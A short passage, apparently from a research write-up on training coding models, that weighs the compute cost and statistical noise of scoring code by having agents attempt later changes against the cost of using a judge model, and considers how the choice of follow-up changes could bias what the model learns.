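It would take far more computing than asking a judge, however. For a single prompt, testing eight versions with five later changes each takes 40 agent runs, whereas a judge needs eight calls. The results would also be noisy. If agents complete about half of the later changes, it would take roughly 640 attempts on each of two versions to detect a difference of 5.6 percentage points, the gap in SWE-Maintain. Training can average over many noisy comparisons, so it doesn't need to settle each one.

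The choice of changes would also affect what the model learns. If every later task added another discount on whole orders, training would favour discount classes even in shops that never needed them. Taking changes from many projects' histories would reduce that problem. Programmers would also have to attempt some of the changes.
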